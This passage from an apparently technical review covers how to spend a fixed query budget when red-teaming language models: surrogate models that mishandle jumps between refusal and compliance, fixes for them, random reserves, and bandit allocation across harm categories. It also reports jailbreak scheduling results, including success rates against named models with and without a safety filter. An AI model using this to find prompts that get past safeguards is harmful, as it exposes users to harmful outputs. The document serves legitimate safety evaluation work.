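The experiment would use 50 requests in each of 12 categories, with ten rewrites of each request. Collecting 100 responses to every request and rewrite would require 660,000 responses. These would cost about 213 dollars at the average price reported in *The Paradox of Robustness*, not counting the judge. Checking the 6,000 rewrites by hand would cost more.

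It isn't clear whether anyone has published such a curve for each harm category. Angell and colleagues have estimated the probability of a harmful response for thousands of rewrites. Adding embeddings and category labels to their data would give a first version without new queries.

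## What do discontinuities do to the selection criteria, and what repairs them?

Language models sometimes refuse one prompt and comply with a close paraphrase. The following calculation shows how badly a Gaussian process can handle this. Suppose a team has tested two prompts in one category, which scored 0 and 1, and an untested prompt lies halfway between them, one unit from each. The surrogate has a prior mean of 0.5, a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the bell-shaped squared-exponential kernel given earlier, a length scale of 2 and no noise.

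The midpoint's score has a correlation of $\rho=e^{-1/8}=0.88$ with each neighbour's score, and the neighbours' scores have a correlation of $r=e^{-1/2}=0.61$ with each other. By symmetry, the predicted mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is

$$s = 0.5\sqrt{1-\frac{2\rho^2}{1+r}} = 0.09.$$

If severity jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between the two tests, the true score at the midpoint is either 0 or 1. The prediction is wrong by more than five standard deviations in both cases.

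The standard deviation depends only on where the team has tested, so it would also be 0.09 if both neighbours had scored 0.5. More tests can make the false confidence worse. Suppose the team tests one more prompt on each side, two units further out, and these also score 0 and 1. Neither result helps locate the jump, but the standard deviation at the midpoint falls to 0.05.

### One length scale for edges and plateaus

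A shorter length scale would make the surrogate less confident at the edge, but it would do the same everywhere else. This table compares the midpoint above with a prompt halfway between two neighbours that both scored 0:

| Length scale | Prediction between 0 and 1 | Prediction between 0 and 0 | Chance of failure between 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 ± 0.09 | −0.05 ± 0.09 | practically 0 |
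| 1 | 0.50 ± 0.30 | −0.03 ± 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 ± 0.49 | 0.36 ± 0.49 | 0.39 |

With a length scale of 0.5, the surrogate's predictions are suitably uncertain at the edge, but it also assigns a 39% chance of failure to a prompt between two harmless neighbours. A team using it would waste tests on uniformly safe areas.

Fitting the length scale to the data doesn't solve this. Suppose four tests in a row, two units apart, score 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the prior mean and standard deviation stay at 0.5, the most probable length scale is about 1.65. If all four had scored 0, the likelihood would have kept rising with the length scale. A single jump therefore shortens the length scale for the whole pool, and in this example it doesn't improve the prediction at the jump, which is still 0.5 ± 0.09.

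Montagna and Tokdar (2013), in *Computer Emulation with Non-Stationary Gaussian Processes*, show similar errors in a fitted surrogate. They sampled, at 15 evenly spaced points, a gentle wave with one tall, narrow peak. The ordinary Gaussian process predicted ripples across much of the range, with error bars too narrow around the peak and too wide elsewhere. A team that always tested the most uncertain input could therefore have tested almost anywhere except the peak next.

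### Where the tests go instead

When the reference score is at the failure threshold of 0.5, the midpoint's expected improvement is 0.035. If the midpoint is equally likely to score 0 or 1, the correct expected improvement is 0.25, about seven times as much.

Expected improvement can also be too high where there is nothing to gain. Suppose four tests in a row score 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the length scale is 2. The surrogate continues the climb beyond the jump, so it predicts 0.90 ± 0.06 halfway between the two prompts that scored 0.8. A team looking for the worst case would set the reference at 0.8, which gives that halfway prompt an expected improvement of 0.103. A prompt far from every test, with a prediction of 0.5 ± 0.5, has an expected improvement of 0.084. The team would therefore test a prompt in the middle of a flat plateau before exploring somewhere new.

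Criteria for mapping the boundary concentrate tests near the jump. Between a prompt that scored 0 and one that scored 1, the predicted mean passes through 0.5, however close together they are. If the pool contains a prompt near that point, its entropy is close to one bit, so the team tests it. Whether the result is 0 or 1, it leaves a smaller gap with the same property. Along a single line this search is efficient, since five tests shrink a gap of 2 units to about 0.06. But a boundary between prompts can extend through hundreds of dimensions, and locating one point on it precisely reveals little about the rest.

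### Categories that jump at different places

Hypervolume criteria combine the errors from several surrogates. In the earlier front, P1 is at (0.8, 0.1), P2 at (0.5, 0.5) and P3 at (0.2, 0.7). Suppose an untested prompt lies halfway between P1 and P3, one unit from each, and P2 is too far away to affect its prediction. With the same settings as before, the surrogates predict 0.50 ± 0.09 in category A and 0.39 ± 0.09 in category B. P2 dominates that pair of means, so the expected hypervolume improvement is only 0.011.

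Suppose both categories jump somewhere between P1 and P3, but at different places. If B rises before A falls, the midpoint scores (0.8, 0.7) and adds 0.24 to the hypervolume. The other three combinations, (0.8, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.1), add nothing. If all four are equally likely, the average gain is 0.06, more than five times the surrogates' figure. EHVI gives the midpoint almost no priority here, even though the response could be severe in both categories, which is the kind EHVI should be good at finding.

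Separate surrogates also have separate length scales. A category with many jumps gets a short one, which makes its surrogate's predictions uncertain throughout the pool, and EHVI gives uncertain tests higher scores. The team may then use much of its budget testing for that harm where it never occurs. Random weights don't avoid the problem, because the combined score can jump wherever any of the categories does.

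### Isolated pockets

A team with tests on both sides of an edge knows the edge exists, but it can miss an isolated pocket of failures if it has only tested the harmless prompts around it. For a prompt in the pocket, halfway between two harmless neighbours, a surrogate with a length scale of 2 predicts −0.05 ± 0.09. The prompt's estimated failure probability, entropy and expected improvement over 0.5 are therefore all practically zero. A search that follows any of these criteria will leave the pocket until last, so it can do worse than random sampling.

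Random sampling has a known chance of success. If a region holds 0.5% of the inputs, the chance that 200 random tests all miss it is

$$(1-0.005)^{200} = 0.37.$$

The team would need about 600 random tests to cut that chance to 5%. If the same 0.5% is split into five pockets of equal size, 200 tests still have a 37% chance of missing all five, and only an 18% chance of hitting a given one.

Spreading the first tests evenly doesn't guarantee success, even with two inputs. In one of Montagna and Tokdar's experiments, 40 well-spread starting points missed a tall central peak. None of the four surrogates they compared could recover the peak from those results, though three gave higher uncertainty estimates in the middle.

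### What theory guarantees

Most theory about expected improvement concerns what happens if testing goes on forever. A search is consistent if the highest score it has found approaches the highest possible score. Yarotsky (2012) points out in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* that a method is consistent for every continuous function only if, for each such function, its tests eventually come arbitrarily close to every input.

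Yarotsky also summarises the positive results. With one input, expected improvement is consistent for continuous functions if the surrogate is Brownian motion or the closely related Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, whose kernel is $\sigma^2e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$. With several inputs, Vazquez and Bect proved consistency for sufficiently rough kernels, provided the function belongs to a class determined by the kernel (its reproducing-kernel Hilbert space). Bull proved how fast the search converges for functions in that class.

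All these functions are continuous, so these guarantees don't cover severity scores that jump. The guarantees also assume a kernel fixed in advance. According to Yarotsky, researchers already knew that versions that keep adjusting the kernel's parameters are inconsistent in some cases.

Vazquez and Bect's proof does not cover the squared-exponential kernel because the kernel is too smooth. The kernel assumes that a function's values on any short interval determine its values everywhere else. The surrogate's uncertainty can therefore shrink to zero across the whole range even if all the tests fall within one short interval.

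Yarotsky constructs an example in which the tests do that. He minimises a function, but the same argument applies to maximising severity scores if the function's sign is changed. The inputs then run from −1 to 1, the true function is a bell curve with the same shape as the kernel, and the first test is at the peak, 0. The next tests are at −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1 and 0.0036. The tenth is less than $10^{-43}$ from the peak, and Yarotsky needed 300-digit arithmetic to calculate it.

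That search has already found the maximum. But someone could add a second, higher peak in an interval that the search never tests, without making the function any less smooth. Every test would return the same score, so the search would follow the same path and never find the higher peak.

Yarotsky's example doesn't show that expected improvement fails on jumps, since both functions in the argument are infinitely smooth. Yarotsky also warns that the example has only one input and that real budgets may be too small for this long-run behaviour to matter. A finite pool removes the difficulty in principle, because without noise expected improvement is zero only for tested prompts, so the search would eventually test the whole pool. This doesn't help in practice when the budget is 200 tests and the pool has a million prompts.

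The example does show that a very smooth kernel can leave a surrogate with almost no uncertainty about places far from any test. Yarotsky recommends rougher kernels, such as those in the Matérn family. In the opening calculation, switching to the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, the roughest commonly used member of that family, with the same length scale of 2 changes the midpoint prediction to 0.5 ± 0.34. The false peak on the plateau also disappears, because the surrogate now predicts 0.77 between the two scores of 0.8. However, the rougher kernel also increases uncertainty in safe areas. Between two scores of 0, the prediction is 0.06 ± 0.34, which implies a 10% chance of failure.

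Changing the kernel takes very little work, so it is a sensible first step. But the surrogate's standard deviation still depends only on where the tests are, so it is no higher at a known jump than on a plateau at the same distance from tests.

### Splitting the input space

If severity is smooth on each side of an edge, the team can fit a separate surrogate to each side. Treed Gaussian processes, which Gramacy and Lee introduced for computer experiments in 2008, do this by repeatedly splitting the input space. Each split divides a region at some value of one input, such as a speed of 50. Each final region gets its own Gaussian process, and the method averages over many possible sets of splits.

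The treed model suits edges that run parallel to the input axes. On a two-input function shaped like a rectangular building, Montagna and Tokdar found that tests chosen with this model tended to fall along the walls. This happened much less on functions with circular edges, which take many small cuts to approximate. For prompts, each cut would use one coordinate of the embedding. A single coordinate rarely has a clear meaning, so there is little reason to expect refusals to begin at a particular value of it.

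Park (2021), in *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*, avoids dividing the whole space. To predict the score at one location, his jump Gaussian process works as follows:

1. Take the nearest tested points, for example the nearest 25.
2. Find the straight boundary that best divides them into two groups with separate Gaussian processes.
3. Predict from the group on the same side as the new location.
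4. Compare this with a model that uses all the neighbours, and keep whichever explains their scores better.

Park tested the method on four artificial functions with two inputs, using 500 noisy observations of each. Near the edges, its average error was about half that of a Gaussian process fitted to the same neighbours without a split. The method did less well at sharp corners and in narrow strips, where one straight line can't separate the regions.

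The reported uncertainty is still incomplete, because the method treats its chosen boundary as known. In the opening example, a boundary just left of the midpoint would give a prediction of 0.94 ± 0.24, and one just right of it would give 0.06 ± 0.24. The two tests are consistent with either boundary. Averaging over both possibilities gives 0.5 ± 0.5, which is the uncertainty a selection criterion should use.

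### Moving the two sides apart

Another repair keeps a single surrogate but adds a coordinate that separates the two sides of a jump. Montagna and Tokdar use a second Gaussian process to learn this coordinate from the scores. If the coordinate puts two inputs far apart, the surrogate treats their scores as nearly unrelated, even if the inputs were originally close together. On the function with a narrow peak, the typical error was 25% lower than with the treed model.

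Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes*, build the coordinate in separate steps with standard software. They first sort the scores into a high group and a low group, ignoring the inputs. Then they train a classifier to predict a point's group from its inputs. They add the predicted probability to the inputs as the extra coordinate and fit a Gaussian process to the enlarged inputs.

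Suppose the classifier gives probabilities of 0 and 1 for the two tested neighbours in the opening example and 0.5 for the midpoint. If the new coordinate has a length scale of 0.25 and the original one keeps its length scale of 2, the midpoint prediction becomes 0.5 ± 0.49. For a prompt between two harmless neighbours, all three probabilities are close to 0, so the prediction stays at −0.05 ± 0.09. The surrogate's uncertainty is now large at the edge and small on the plateau, which no single length scale could achieve.

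Flowers and colleagues compared their method with Park's method, an ordinary Gaussian process and two local versions, though they left the ordinary one out of the largest test. Their method had the lowest error in 96 of 100 runs on one two-input function, 76 of 100 on another with a star-shaped edge, and 27 of 30 on a four-input function. On a simulation of transport vehicles in a factory, it had the lowest error in 95 of 100 runs, but only by a small margin. The data sets had about 9,500 to 100,000 points, nearly all used for training.

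The method assumes two levels of output, and Flowers and colleagues leave noisy outputs to future work. Both restrictions limit its use in red teaming, because a judge's scores may cluster around refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and repeated responses to one prompt can fall into different clusters.

### Discarding neighbours from the other side

Adjetey and She (2025), in *Mind the Jumps*, also predict each point from its neighbours, but they don't look for a boundary. Their robust local Gaussian process treats neighbours with unusual scores as outliers and reduces their influence. The user can limit the share of neighbours treated as outliers, or let the method set the limit by counting the scores far from the median. At a test point near several edges, the error was 2.85 with a 10% limit and 0.31 with the automatic one.

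The method was usually among the most accurate on four real data sets with two to six inputs. However, a simpler tree model matched it on carbon nanotube growth data, and four of the nine alternatives had slightly lower errors on cancer cell data.

The method has a serious drawback for red teaming. If 24 neighbours are harmless and one fails, the method discards the failure. That may improve the average prediction, but the failure could be the team's only sign of a pocket of failures.

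### Classifying before predicting

In some systems, a jump separates kinds of behaviour that the tester can recognise. Ghosh, Gavaghan and Mirams (2018), in *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces*, study a simulation of how drugs affect heart cells. They want to predict how long each electrical pulse lasts, but with some inputs the cell never fires, and with others it never returns to rest. They first train a classifier to recognise these two cases and the normal one, then fit a Gaussian process to the pulse length in the normal region only. They choose tests adaptively in both steps, first where the predicted class is uncertain and then where the predicted pulse length is. They report a significant reduction in the computation needed.

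A red team could do something similar by first predicting whether the target model will refuse, and then predicting severity for the cases in which it complies. If $\pi_c(x)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ produces behaviour $c$, and $\text{EI}_c(x)$ is the expected improvement given that behaviour, the overall value is

$$\text{EI}(x)=\sum_c \pi_c(x)\,\text{EI}_c(x).$$

In the opening example, suppose the midpoint is equally likely to produce a refusal, which scores 0, or compliance, which scores 1. With the reference at 0.5, the midpoint's correct expected improvement is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

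The same averaging works for hypervolume. If the levels in A and B are equally likely and independent, the prompt between P1 and P3 gets its correct value of 0.06. Each category may need its own classifier, although a single refusal classifier could cover the jumps that all the categories share. Each classifier also needs examples of both behaviours. If 1% of prompts produce failures, 200 random tests provide only about two.

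### Choosing tests around a jump

Most of this work improves predictions from existing data, and fewer experiments use the improved surrogate to choose the next test. Montagna and Tokdar's largest such experiment used two functions with six inputs. They started each surrogate with the same 120 tests, then added 80 more where that surrogate was most uncertain. Error fell more with their surrogate than with the alternatives. With two inputs, their method mostly chose tests along the edges.

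Park, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Adaptive Design for Jump Regression Estimation*, use a more direct signal. At each location, they split the surrounding tests into two halves and estimate the score from each half separately. On smooth ground, the two estimates $\hat m_1(x)$ and $\hat m_2(x)$ nearly agree. Near a jump, they differ. The method draws new tests at random, with a probability proportional to

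$$\frac{\exp\bigl[(\hat m_1(x)-\hat m_2(x))^2/\sigma^2\bigr]}{\text{density of earlier tests near }x},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Dividing by the density discourages the tests from piling up in one place. When the noise is large, even a real jump has little effect on the formula, so the method spreads its tests more widely.

They tried this on three artificial functions with two or three inputs and jumps of 0.3. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, adaptive selection gave much lower errors near the jumps than random or evenly spread tests did. When the standard deviation was 1, adaptive selection had no advantage. Away from the jumps, the way they chose the tests made no difference at any noise level.

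A single pass/fail result for a prompt that fails half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5. A jump in failure probability from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore be hard to detect without repeating the test, while one from 0.01 to 0.99 would be obvious. A red team can also ignore jumps that stay below the failure threshold, such as a jump in severity from 0.1 to 0.4, but this method would still concentrate tests around them.

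### From six inputs to several hundred

The experiments used far fewer inputs than a prompt embedding has, and often far more tests than a red team can afford:

| Method | Inputs | Data | Adaptive tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra coordinate (Montagna and Tokdar) | 1, 2 and 6 | 10 to 200 tests | Yes, with 2 and 6 inputs |
| Jump Gaussian process (Park) | 2 | 500 tests | No |
| Modular version (Flowers and colleagues) | 2 and 4 | about 9,500 to 100,000 points | No |
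| Robust local version (Adjetey and She), real data | 2 to 6 | 52 to 17,519 points | No |
| Robust local version, artificial data | 10 to 500 | 10 tests per input | No |
| Sampling near jumps (Park and colleagues) | 2 and 3 | up to 12,500 tests | Yes |

Adjetey and She report that treed models could take several hours with only ten inputs. The jump Gaussian process was already slow and inaccurate at ten, and it became unstable beyond that. It is likely to have trouble with 25 neighbours in 400 dimensions, because a flat boundary can almost always divide the neighbours in any way, so their positions cannot rule out a wrong division.

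Only the robust local version has results for inputs with about as many dimensions as an embedding. It was tested on artificial functions with one flat boundary through the middle of the input space and average scores of 0 on one side and 11 on the other. Its error was lower than that of a deep Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, but the difference from the deep Gaussian process was often small. With ten inputs, the error was 5.57 for the local method and 5.79 for the deep Gaussian process, and with 300 inputs it was 6.93 and 7.04.

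These figures may be much less impressive than they look. The paper labels them mean squared errors, which would make the typical error about 2.6. But its other accuracy measure ranges from 2.9 to 3.9 for the robust method at the same input sizes, when it should be well below the typical error for a sensible forecast. The figures would make more sense as root mean squared errors. In that case, from about 75 inputs upwards the method would do no better than always guessing the overall average, which would give an error of about 6.1.

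Even under the rule of ten tests per input, an embedding with 400 numbers would need 4,000 tests, which would cost 164,000 dollars at 41 dollars each. A team could first compress its embeddings to five or six numbers, but this can create new jumps by placing prompts with very different outcomes at nearly the same point.

The modular method and the two-step classifier seem the easiest to adapt to prompts. The team can use any classifier that handles high-dimensional embeddings, and the modular method adds only one coordinate, whatever the embedding's dimension. Neither method has a published test on prompts. With so few failures to learn from, a simple, strongly regularized classifier is probably the safest choice.

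### Keeping some tests random

None of these repairs finds a pocket that no test has touched. The simplest protection is to reserve part of the budget for prompts chosen without the surrogate. Yarotsky mentions that alternating the search with a fixed sequence of tests that eventually comes close to every input is a trivial way to restore consistency. For a finite pool, the team can use random draws.

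With a total budget of 200, the chance of hitting a failure region at least once with the random tests alone is:

| Random tests | Region holds 5% of the pool | Region holds 0.5% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 40 | 87% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 63% |

A reserve of 40 tests therefore protects well against missing a moderately large region that the surrogate wrongly predicts is safe. It helps much less with a small region, and even using the whole budget for random tests leaves a substantial chance of missing one.

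Evenly spread tests can do better than random ones when the input has few dimensions and the region is wider than the gaps between tests. A prompt embedding has too many dimensions for this. Choosing prompts that are as far apart as possible also favours unusual prompts at the edge of the pool over ordinary requests. Spreading tests across known topics or attack styles is more practical, but it helps only if the pockets follow those groupings.

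When a random test finds an unexpected failure, the team should test a few close rewrites to see whether nearby prompts also fail before adding the result to the surrogate's data. With a length scale of 2, a single score of 1 raises the prediction to 0.94 for a prompt one unit away that has no other tests near it. If the failure covers only a tiny region, the criterion will then select a run of harmless neighbours.

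## How should a fixed budget be divided among categories, prompts and repeats?

A selection criterion ranks candidates for the next test. A team with a budget of 200 queries must also decide how many tests to run before it starts adapting, how many to run at once, how to divide them among the harm categories and when to repeat a prompt.

Suppose a team has a separate pool of prompts written to provoke each of four categories of harm, A to D. A random prompt from A's pool produces a failure 20% of the time. The rates are 10% for B, 5% for C and 2% for D, but the team doesn't know any of the four rates in advance.

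### Tests before adapting

Published searches start in very different ways. Lee and colleagues spent 50 of their 20,000 queries on random prompts, while Cole and colleagues spent 40 of 200 simulator runs on the initial design and Booth and colleagues spent 100 of 200. What matters more than the share is how many failures the first tests are likely to include, because a surrogate can't learn where failures are from harmless responses alone. With a failure rate of $f$, the number of random tests that gives a 95% chance of at least one failure is

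$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)},$$

rounded up. That is 14 tests for A, 29 for B, 59 for C and 149 for D.

Small samples can also put the categories in the wrong order. A's failure rate is twice B's, but after ten tests each, B will have more failures than A about 16% of the time and the same number about 21% of the time. With 30 tests each, B will still be ahead about 10% of the time. Ten tests per category are therefore enough to start adapting but too few to stop testing a category.

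Results from earlier testing can replace some of these first tests. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* measures how much they help compared with two other kinds of information. Past success rates came from running its library of 30 attacks on 50 earlier requests. For semantic matching, a language model read descriptions of the attacks and judged which ones suited the new request. Live feedback came from requests tested earlier in the same run. The test used 100 new requests, with up to five attempts at each. These are the percentages of requests on which an attack succeeded against GPT-5.2:

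| Other information used | With past rates: first attempt | With past rates: within five | Without past rates: first attempt | Without past rates: within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 77 | 5 | 19 |
| Semantic matching | 39 | 79 | 20 | 55 |
| Live feedback | 43 | 78 | 40 | 64 |
| Both | 44 | 80 | 32 | 61 |

Live feedback alone did slightly better than past rates alone at the first attempt (40% against 36%), but past rates did much better within five attempts (77% against 64%). Adding the other information to past rates improved results within five attempts by at most three percentage points. Without past rates, live feedback helped most, and adding semantic matching to it made the results slightly worse.

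The past rates came from the model without extra defences and became much less useful when the researchers added a safety filter. The attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten, and success within five attempts fell from 77% to 19%. Semantic matching alone raised it to 28%, live feedback alone to 25%, and the two together to 35%.

Live feedback can also make results worse when the old order is good. Thompson sampling reduced first-attempt success from 92% to 86% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59% to 50% on Gemma 4 26B. This version counted each attack's past record as only five tests, so its random draws would rank an attack with a 90% past success rate below one with a 70% rate about a quarter of the time.

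### Costs outside the budget

Collecting the past results by running 30 attacks once on each of 50 requests takes another 1,500 attempts per model, whereas the test itself allowed at most 500. On GPT-5.2 without the filter, semantic matching used about 12,000 tokens per request, compared with about 3,400 for the attacks. However, around 90% of the matching tokens came from a cache.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* has a larger hidden overhead. Its selection system ran 10,000 training trials against the target model before a benchmark test on 400 harmful requests, then made up to 150 attempts at each request. The training comes to 25 trials per request, and one simulation took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time. A budget of 200 queries would cover 2% of the training. The training is easier to justify if a team can reuse the trained system on many models, but a comparison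 with a method that starts untrained should still count it.

### Batch size

Suppose each test is a 40-minute agent task, and the team runs 40 initial tests together before choosing the other 160. If all the tests in a batch run at once, the waiting times are:

| Batch size after the initial tests | Rounds, including the first | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 107 hours |
| 10 | 17 | 11 hours |
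| 40 | 5 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Running tests in batches of ten instead of one at a time saves four days. Batches of 40 save another eight hours but leave the team only four chances to adapt. Cole and colleagues found that batches of ten produced maps about as good as those from single tests, though their test function had only six inputs. Ten seems a reasonable starting point for a 200-query budget. If the target model answers in seconds and an automatic judge scores the responses, the team can use smaller batches.

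### Sharing tests among categories

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has several machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play next. Here the four pools are the machines, and a failure counts as a payout.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each category's failure rate. Suppose ten tests in each category produce two failures in A, one in B and none in C or D. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the distributions are Beta(3, 9), Beta(2, 10), Beta(1, 11) and Beta(1, 11). The team draws one value from each distribution and tests the category with the highest draw. A will have the highest draw 63% of the time, B 25%, and C and D 6% each. To fill a batch, the team can repeat the draw for every test, so a batch of ten will usually include more than one category.

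Thompson sampling is designed to collect many failures. If the team wants to measure all four failure rates, greedy variance reduction is a better fit. Each new test goes to the category where it would most reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate. For a category with failure rate $p$ and $n$ tests so far, one more test reduces that variance from $p(1-p)/n$ to $p(1-p)/(n+1)$. Each category's share of the tests therefore ends up roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

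Elimination rules test every option equally, drop the weakest and continue with the rest. They are risky for choosing among harm categories, because ten tests of category D will find nothing 82% of the time. They make more sense for choosing among prompts within a category.

### A minimum for each category

Suppose the team reserves 20 of its 200 queries for repeating prompts that fail and uses the other 180 for new prompts, drawn at random from whichever pool it chooses. The table compares four ways to divide the 180. It assumes that the team correctly identifies A as the category with the most failures, which makes the plan with only ten tests in each other category look better than it should.

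| Plan | Tests in A, B, C, D | Expected failures | Chance of none in B | Chance of none in C | Chance of none in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 45, 45, 45, 45 | 16.7 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Variance reduction | 68, 51, 37, 24 | 21.0 | 0.5% | 15% | 62% |
| Ten each, the rest to A | 150, 10, 10, 10 | 31.7 | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| Thirty each, the rest to A | 90, 30, 30, 30 | 23.1 | 4% | 21% | 55% |

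Raising the minimum from ten tests to 30 reduces the expected number of failures found by 8.6, or 27%. The team expects to find 12 fewer in A and 3.4 more in the other categories. But the chance of finding nothing in C falls from 60% to 21%. The team can also conclude more from finding no failures. If 30 random tests find none, the team can rule out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, while ten tests would only rule out rates above 26%.

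For most red teams the minimum is probably worthwhile, because they are unlikely to learn as much from a thirtieth failure in A as from a first failure in C. The 30-test minimum would also score higher than the ten-test one if repeated finds earned logarithmic credit, as in multiclass active search. But a minimum of 30 can still easily miss rare harms, and D is more likely than not to produce no failures.

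The budget limits how thoroughly the least-tested category can be tested. Four categories would need 59 tests each, or 236 in total, to have a 95% chance of revealing a 5% failure rate in each one. With 12 categories, an equal split of 200 queries allows only 16 or 17 tests per category. A team in that position could merge related categories, get a larger budget or decide openly which harms it will test less thoroughly.

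### When tests differ in cost

If one category needs human raters and another doesn't, the team should measure its budget in dollars instead of tests. If tests in A find failures twice as often as tests in B but cost four times as much, A produces half as many failures per dollar as B.

In *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026) develop a rule for bandits with both several objectives and unequal costs, a combination they believe they are the first to study. They had in mind a developer choosing among models, prompt templates and settings. The rule is to test every option once, then divide an optimistic estimate of each option's hypervolume by an optimistically low estimate of its cost and test the option with the highest ratio.

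A red team shouldn't use the same numerator. It is the hypervolume of a single option measured from zero, which equals the product of the option's average scores. In the running example of four prompts, P1 at (0.8, 0.1) has a hypervolume of 0.08, P3 at (0.2, 0.7) has 0.14 and P2 at (0.5, 0.5) has 0.25. With equal costs, the rule would eventually assign nearly all tests to P2, which only just fails in either category. That makes sense for a developer who will keep using the best option. A red team could instead divide the expected hypervolume improvement, or the expected number of new failures, by the cost.

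Xue and colleagues prove that the number of tests spent on an inferior option grows at most logarithmically with the budget. This bound is too loose to be useful for small budgets. With two objectives, equal costs and a budget of 200 tests, it allows over 6,000 tests of each inferior option.

### Fixed budget or fixed confidence

A fixed-confidence rule continues testing until the chance of a wrong answer falls below a chosen level, such as 5%. A fixed-budget rule stops after a set number of tests and is designed to minimize that chance.

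The difference matters because the team can't predict how many tests a fixed-confidence rule will need. The number needed to tell which of two prompts fails more often grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between their failure rates, so a gap of 0.1 needs about 64 times as many tests as a gap of 0.8. If the team has promised 95% confidence and the gap is small enough, the budget will run out before the rule stops.

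*Bandit Pareto Set Identification* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2023) explains why a fixed-confidence rule is hard to adapt to a fixed budget. The team would have to tune the rule using the problem's overall difficulty, which depends on the gaps between the unknown averages. The paper's own rules need only the number of options and the budget.

One of them uses sequential halving, which divides the budget equally among rounds and drops half the options after each round. With 16 prompts and 200 queries, the schedule is:

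| Round | Prompts still in testing | New tests of each | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 | 50 |

Rounding down the numbers of tests leaves six queries unused. The tests within a round can run in parallel, so the whole search could take less than three hours even if each task takes 40 minutes. The alternative, successive rejects, drops one prompt at a time and needs 15 rounds.

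With one category, both methods drop the prompts with the lowest average scores. To find a Pareto front, Kone and colleagues instead stop testing the prompts whose status is clearest, whether they are on the front or off it. They measure how clear a prompt's status is by its gap, roughly how far the average scores would have to move to change that status. In the running example, P1's gap is 0.3, because if its score in A fell by 0.3, P2 would dominate it. The gaps for P2, P3 and P4 are all 0.2. If the estimated averages matched those in the example, the method would first stop testing P1 and record it as on the front, then use the remaining queries on the prompts that are harder to classify.

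The chance of getting the front wrong falls exponentially as the budget grows, but the proven bound on that chance is very loose. With two categories, gaps of 0.2 and 16 prompts, three of them on the front, the bound for successive rejects stays above 5% until the budget reaches about 450,000 tests. The method may need far fewer tests in practice, so experiments are a better guide than the bound.

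### Recovering a front of prompts

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of elimination to language-model prompts in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*. They tested prompts for summarizing news articles, and their two objectives were short summaries and close overlap with a reference text, rather than harms. Each test ran one prompt on a randomly chosen article, using Llama 3 8B or Gemma 7B.

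The team compared elimination with testing every prompt equally. With 100 prompts and eight to ten tests per prompt, elimination recovered about 90% of the true front's hypervolume. Equal testing already recovered most of it, with a percentage in the low to mid 80s.

In one experiment with 100 prompts and three tests per prompt, plain elimination did no better than equal testing, with a hypervolume of 0.150 against 0.152. A version that used a small neural network to share information among prompts with similar embeddings reached 0.163. At ten tests per prompt, plain elimination had the highest hypervolume, 0.175, compared with 0.172 for the neural-network version and 0.163 for equal testing. Sharing information seems most useful when there are too few results to judge each prompt separately, as is usual in red teaming.

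Elimination had a much larger advantage when Li and colleagues looked for the single prompt with the highest overlap that also met a minimum for brevity. It achieved more than 80% of the best possible score on one combination of model and dataset and more than 90% on another, while equal testing achieved 20–50%. The scoring exaggerates the difference somewhat, because any choice that missed the minimum by more than 10% scored zero.

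### A new prompt or a repeat?

If the aim is to find as many failing prompts as possible and the untested prompts all look alike, new prompts are better than repeats. Suppose 5% of prompts each fail 20% of the time and the rest never fail. Sending 200 prompts once each reveals two failing prompts on average. Sending 40 prompts five times each reveals only 1.3, because some of the repeats go to prompts that have already failed.

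Repeats are worth more when the team wants to know how often particular prompts fail. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, start with a fixed list of prompts and estimate how many have a pass rate above a chosen threshold. The same method can count prompts whose failure rate is above a threshold. Let $q$ be the current probability that a prompt's rate exceeds the threshold, and $q'$ the probability after one more response. The greedy rule sends the prompt with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty,

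$$\text{value}=q(1-q)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[q'(1-q')\bigr].$$

For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and all failure rates equally plausible at the start, the values are:

| Results so far | Probability that the failure rate exceeds 0.5 | Value of another response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| One failure in two | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| Three failures in five | 0.66 | 0.018 |
| Five failures in five | 0.98 | 0.0004 |

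In this example, the rule tries every prompt once before repeating any, then returns to the prompts with mixed results. With a million prompts and 200 queries, it would never repeat one. A team that expects most prompts to be safe should choose a starting distribution that reflects this. Testing a new prompt then removes less uncertainty, so the rule may return sooner to a prompt that has failed once.

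### What adaptive repeats saved

Kher and colleagues compared the greedy rule and Thompson sampling with cycling through the prompts in order. They used four benchmarks: 80 comparisons between two chatbots (MT-Bench), 100 harmful requests (JailbreakBench), 15 simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and 27 web-search questions (GAIA). They stored many responses to each prompt and replayed the selection 1,000 times.

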